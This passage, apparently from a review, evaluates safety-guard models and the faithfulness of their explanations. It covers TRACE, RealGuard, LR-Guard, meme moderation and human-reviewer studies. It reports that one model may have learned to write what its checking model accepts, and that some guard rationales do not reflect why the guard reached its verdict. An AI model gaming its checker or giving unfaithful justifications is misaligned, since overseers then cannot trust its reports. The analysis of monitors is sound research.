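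A guard's attribution rate can fall even if its rationales for the same memes did not get worse. Suppose one guard flags 60 of 100 harmful memes and names the right target for 54 of those, or 90%. A better guard flags 80 and names the right target for 64 of those, or 80%. The better guard explains ten more memes correctly, but its attribution rate is lower because the extra memes it catches are harder. Comparing methods only on memes that both classified correctly would remove this effect.

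Comparing models of different sizes only by accuracy can miss other differences between them. With simple reasoning, the 7B and 32B models had almost the same average accuracy (63.7% and 63.2%), but the larger model scored nine points higher on attribution and about two points lower on visual evidence.

One meme shows how a correct verdict can come with the wrong reason. Its caption jokes that people cannot die of COVID if they kill themselves, and the image includes a face and a spray bottle. Thyme enlarged both, identified the bottle as hand sanitiser, and explained that the meme was harmful because it implied that hand sanitiser was a vaccine. The harm was actually in the caption. The rationale still had a visual evidence score of 0.867, because the score gives a trivial detail the same weight as the claim that the verdict rests on. Two false claims out of 15 would give that score.

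Wang and colleagues then trained the 7B model to make fewer false claims by rewarding its use of image tools only when the resulting rationales were better supported than those it wrote without tools. Its visual evidence score rose to between 94.5% and 97.8%, with accuracy close to Thyme's. However, training and testing used the same scoring procedure, so the model may partly have learned to write what the checking model accepts. It can also raise its score by making fewer and safer claims. For the COVID meme, the new rationale discusses only the captions and does not mention the bottle. This is not evidence that the model interprets images more accurately, though a reviewer might well prefer the new rationale.

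### Locating the unsafe passage

In a long text, a reviewer also needs to know where the harm is. In one case from *TRACE*, someone asks how to hide mace from airport security. The assistant refuses, but its reasoning trace describes ways to do it. An "unsafe" verdict on the trace is correct, but the reviewer still has to search for the passage.

The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and 5,000 sets, each containing a prompt, a reasoning trace and a response. Three large language models labelled each part and quoted the words that supported their label. The majority vote decided the final label. A quotation was kept only if it came from a model that had voted with the majority and its exact words appeared in the source. When no quotation met both conditions, people annotated the text instead.

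Three of the guard families in the test explain their verdicts. The evidence score is the word overlap between the explanation and the quoted evidence.

| Guard | Prompts, verdict F1 | Prompts, evidence | Traces, verdict F1 | Traces, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 11.7 | 84.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 10.7 | 79.6 | 12.6 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.6 | 9.5 | 80.1 | 14.6 |

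The benchmark's makers conclude that guards struggle to find the evidence for their verdicts. The gap is striking, but the score penalises long explanations and gives little credit for accurate paraphrases. The average also includes safe texts, which make up 43% of the prompts and 54% of the traces, and it is hard to say which words of an innocent question are the evidence that it is innocent. Testing whether these guards can locate harm would require asking them for exact quotations from unsafe texts, and reporting separately how much of the evidence they found and how much irrelevant text they included.

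*TRACE* also tests whether guards can name the category of harm in a prompt. PolyGuard 8B, the multilingual guard, had the highest F1 for verdicts on prompts (91.2) but only 16.6 for categories. YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored 53.2 for categories and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 62.3. Unfamiliar category definitions could explain much of this, as with Llama Guard 3 on GuardZoo, so a low score does not necessarily mean the guard misunderstood the harm.

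### RealGuard's explanations on request

Some recent guards reason in internal states instead of text and write an explanation only when asked. After reading a conversation, *RealGuard*'s guard feeds its internal state back in as its next input, up to six times, and then outputs its labels. The 8B version averaged 1.6 of these steps. To produce an explanation, a separate 1B model, the audit decoder, reads the conversation and the guard's internal states. The verdict takes 57 milliseconds, and the explanation adds 245.

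The decoder was trained on shortened versions of GuardReasoner's training rationales, which GPT-4o had written to fit the correct labels. It was therefore trained to reproduce GPT-4o's justifications, whether or not they reflected how the guard reached its verdicts.

The language model Qwen3.5-27B graded the explanations. Its instructions were to accept any explanation that was broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement, even if it was brief or incomplete. The same model had shortened the rationales used in training, which may have biased its grades towards the decoder's style.

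In a second test, label recovery, the grader predicted the label mainly from the explanation but could also read the conversation. To see what the decoder relied on, the RealGuard team trained versions of it that received only the conversation or only the internal states.

| What the decoder reads | Label recovery, F1 | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and 8B guard's states | 83.9 | 87.7% |
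| Conversation and 3B guard's states | 83.9 | 86.5% |
| Conversation only | 82.3 | 83.8% |
| 8B guard's states only | 82.1 | 59.0% |
| 3B guard's states only | 81.4 | 38.1% |

The highest acceptability, 87.73%, is only four points above that of a decoder with no access to the guard's internal states. Most of the acceptable explanations therefore reveal little about the guard, since a model that had read only the conversation could have written equally acceptable ones. The extra points suggest that the internal states contain some useful information, perhaps only which verdict the guard is about to give.

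Label recovery is even less informative, because a grader that sees the conversation can judge it directly, and the table gives no score for a grader without an explanation. The explanations can also state the verdict outright. In one example, the decoder wrote that a response "is unharmful", so the grader could recover the label without understanding the reasons. This would explain why the 3B guard's states alone gave a recovery score of 81.4 even though the grader rejected most of the explanations.

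The test also compares the grader's answer with the correct label, not with the guard's verdict. If the guard wrongly passed a harmful response and the explanation accurately conveyed its mistaken reasons, a grader relying on that explanation would answer "safe", and the test would count this as a failure. A more useful version would hide the conversation, remove any sentence that states the verdict from the explanation, and ask the grader to predict what the guard decided. The guard's errors would be the most revealing cases, because an explanation based only on the conversation should often point to the opposite verdict.

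The grading seems fairly reliable. People applied the same criteria to 386 explanations and agreed with the language model grader on 95.6% of the recovered labels and 94.8% of the acceptability ratings. If both accepted about 88% of explanations, they would agree 78% of the time by chance, so 94.8% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.76. But this confirms only that the model applied lenient criteria much as people would.

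An explanation can sound acceptable even when the verdict is wrong. In one conversation, a user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal and the assistant answered that it was not, although digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The dataset labels the response harmful, but the decoder classified it as harmless because it "provides factual information". A reviewer who did not know the drug would have found nothing wrong with that explanation. The RealGuard team acknowledges that an explanation's usefulness in review does not show that it reflects what caused the verdict.

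### LR-Guard and its teacher's text

LR-Guard, the successor to ARBITER, can decode its 32 learned tokens into text. Islam and colleagues assigned eight tokens to the argument for "safe", eight to the argument for "unsafe" and 16 to the deliberation. An extra set of weights uses the internal states for the prompt and these tokens to generate whichever part the user requests. It was trained to reproduce the text that ARBITER, LR-Guard's teacher, had generated for the same prompt.

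The main test measures how closely the reconstructed text resembles ARBITER's. A separate model converts each text into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Average similarity ranges from 0.83 to 0.89 across the nine combinations of training and test data.

All ARBITER texts follow the same pattern, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated texts would be. Two deliberations about the same prompt can also share most of their wording but reach opposite conclusions. One annotator compared the reconstructed and original texts for 100 prompts from WildGuardMix, where average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89.

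| Judgement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Argument for "safe" keeps its meaning | 89% |
| Argument for "unsafe" keeps its meaning | 95% |
| Deliberation keeps its meaning | 84% |
| All three parts keep their meaning | 72% |
| Deliberation agrees with LR-Guard's verdict | 85% |

More than a quarter of the reconstructions therefore changed the meaning of at least one part, despite the high similarity scores. The deliberation, which should explain the final choice, was the least reliable part.

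Even a perfect copy of ARBITER's explanation would not tell a reader why LR-Guard reached its verdict, because the text describes ARBITER's reasoning. It might not describe that reasoning accurately either, since ARBITER's deliberations led to its label in only about 85% of the cases people checked. LR-Guard learned from correct labels as well as from ARBITER, and the two sometimes give different verdicts.

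The experiment that swapped LR-Guard's internal states between prompts is better evidence, but it concerns the verdict, not the explanation. Islam and colleagues could extend the test by reconstructing the written deliberation after each swap. If a swap changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" and the deliberation changed with it, both would at least depend on the same states. If the deliberation stayed the same, it would probably be coming from the prompt, which is also an input to the reconstruction. Reconstructing the deliberation from the prompt alone would provide the same control as RealGuard's conversation-only decoder.

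### Effects on human reviewers

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, to plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve their goal. A moderator's goal is to uphold the guard's correct verdicts and overturn its wrong ones. An explanation that makes moderators accept both correct and wrong verdicts more often gives the guard more influence without helping moderators catch its mistakes.

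In the study closest to moderation, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 ordinary users reviewed a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. They were asked to report illegal content under the right legal provision. One group saw a single provision suggested by an AI system, with a short rationale. Another saw AI-generated arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. In both groups with AI help, the output was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

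When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw one suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made those reasons worse than with no AI. No group saw a suggestion without a rationale, so the harm may have come from the suggestion and not from the rationale. Still, a service that used ARBITER could try showing reviewers its two arguments without its conclusion.

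In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice with and without explanations, although the task was to judge used-car prices. The advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations made the 240 participants' decisions more accurate, but also led them to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

Following advice more often improves decisions when three-quarters of the advice is right, but moderators who review flagged messages may see a much smaller share of correct verdicts. In the earlier example of live traffic in which one message in 1,000 was harmful, fewer than two flags in 100 were correct. Moderators there would need to overrule the guard on nearly every flag, so explanations that led them to follow it more often would probably make their decisions worse.

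Explanations may help more when they direct people to something they can check. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave non-experts an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the underlying evidence. People used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. Warren concludes that evidence and written explanations together give valuable support for decisions.

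Moderators can check a rationale against the message itself, which takes seconds for a one-line prompt. When the text is a reasoning trace of several thousand words, reviewers have more reason to trust the rationale without reading the trace. An exact quotation from the trace would give them something to check quickly.
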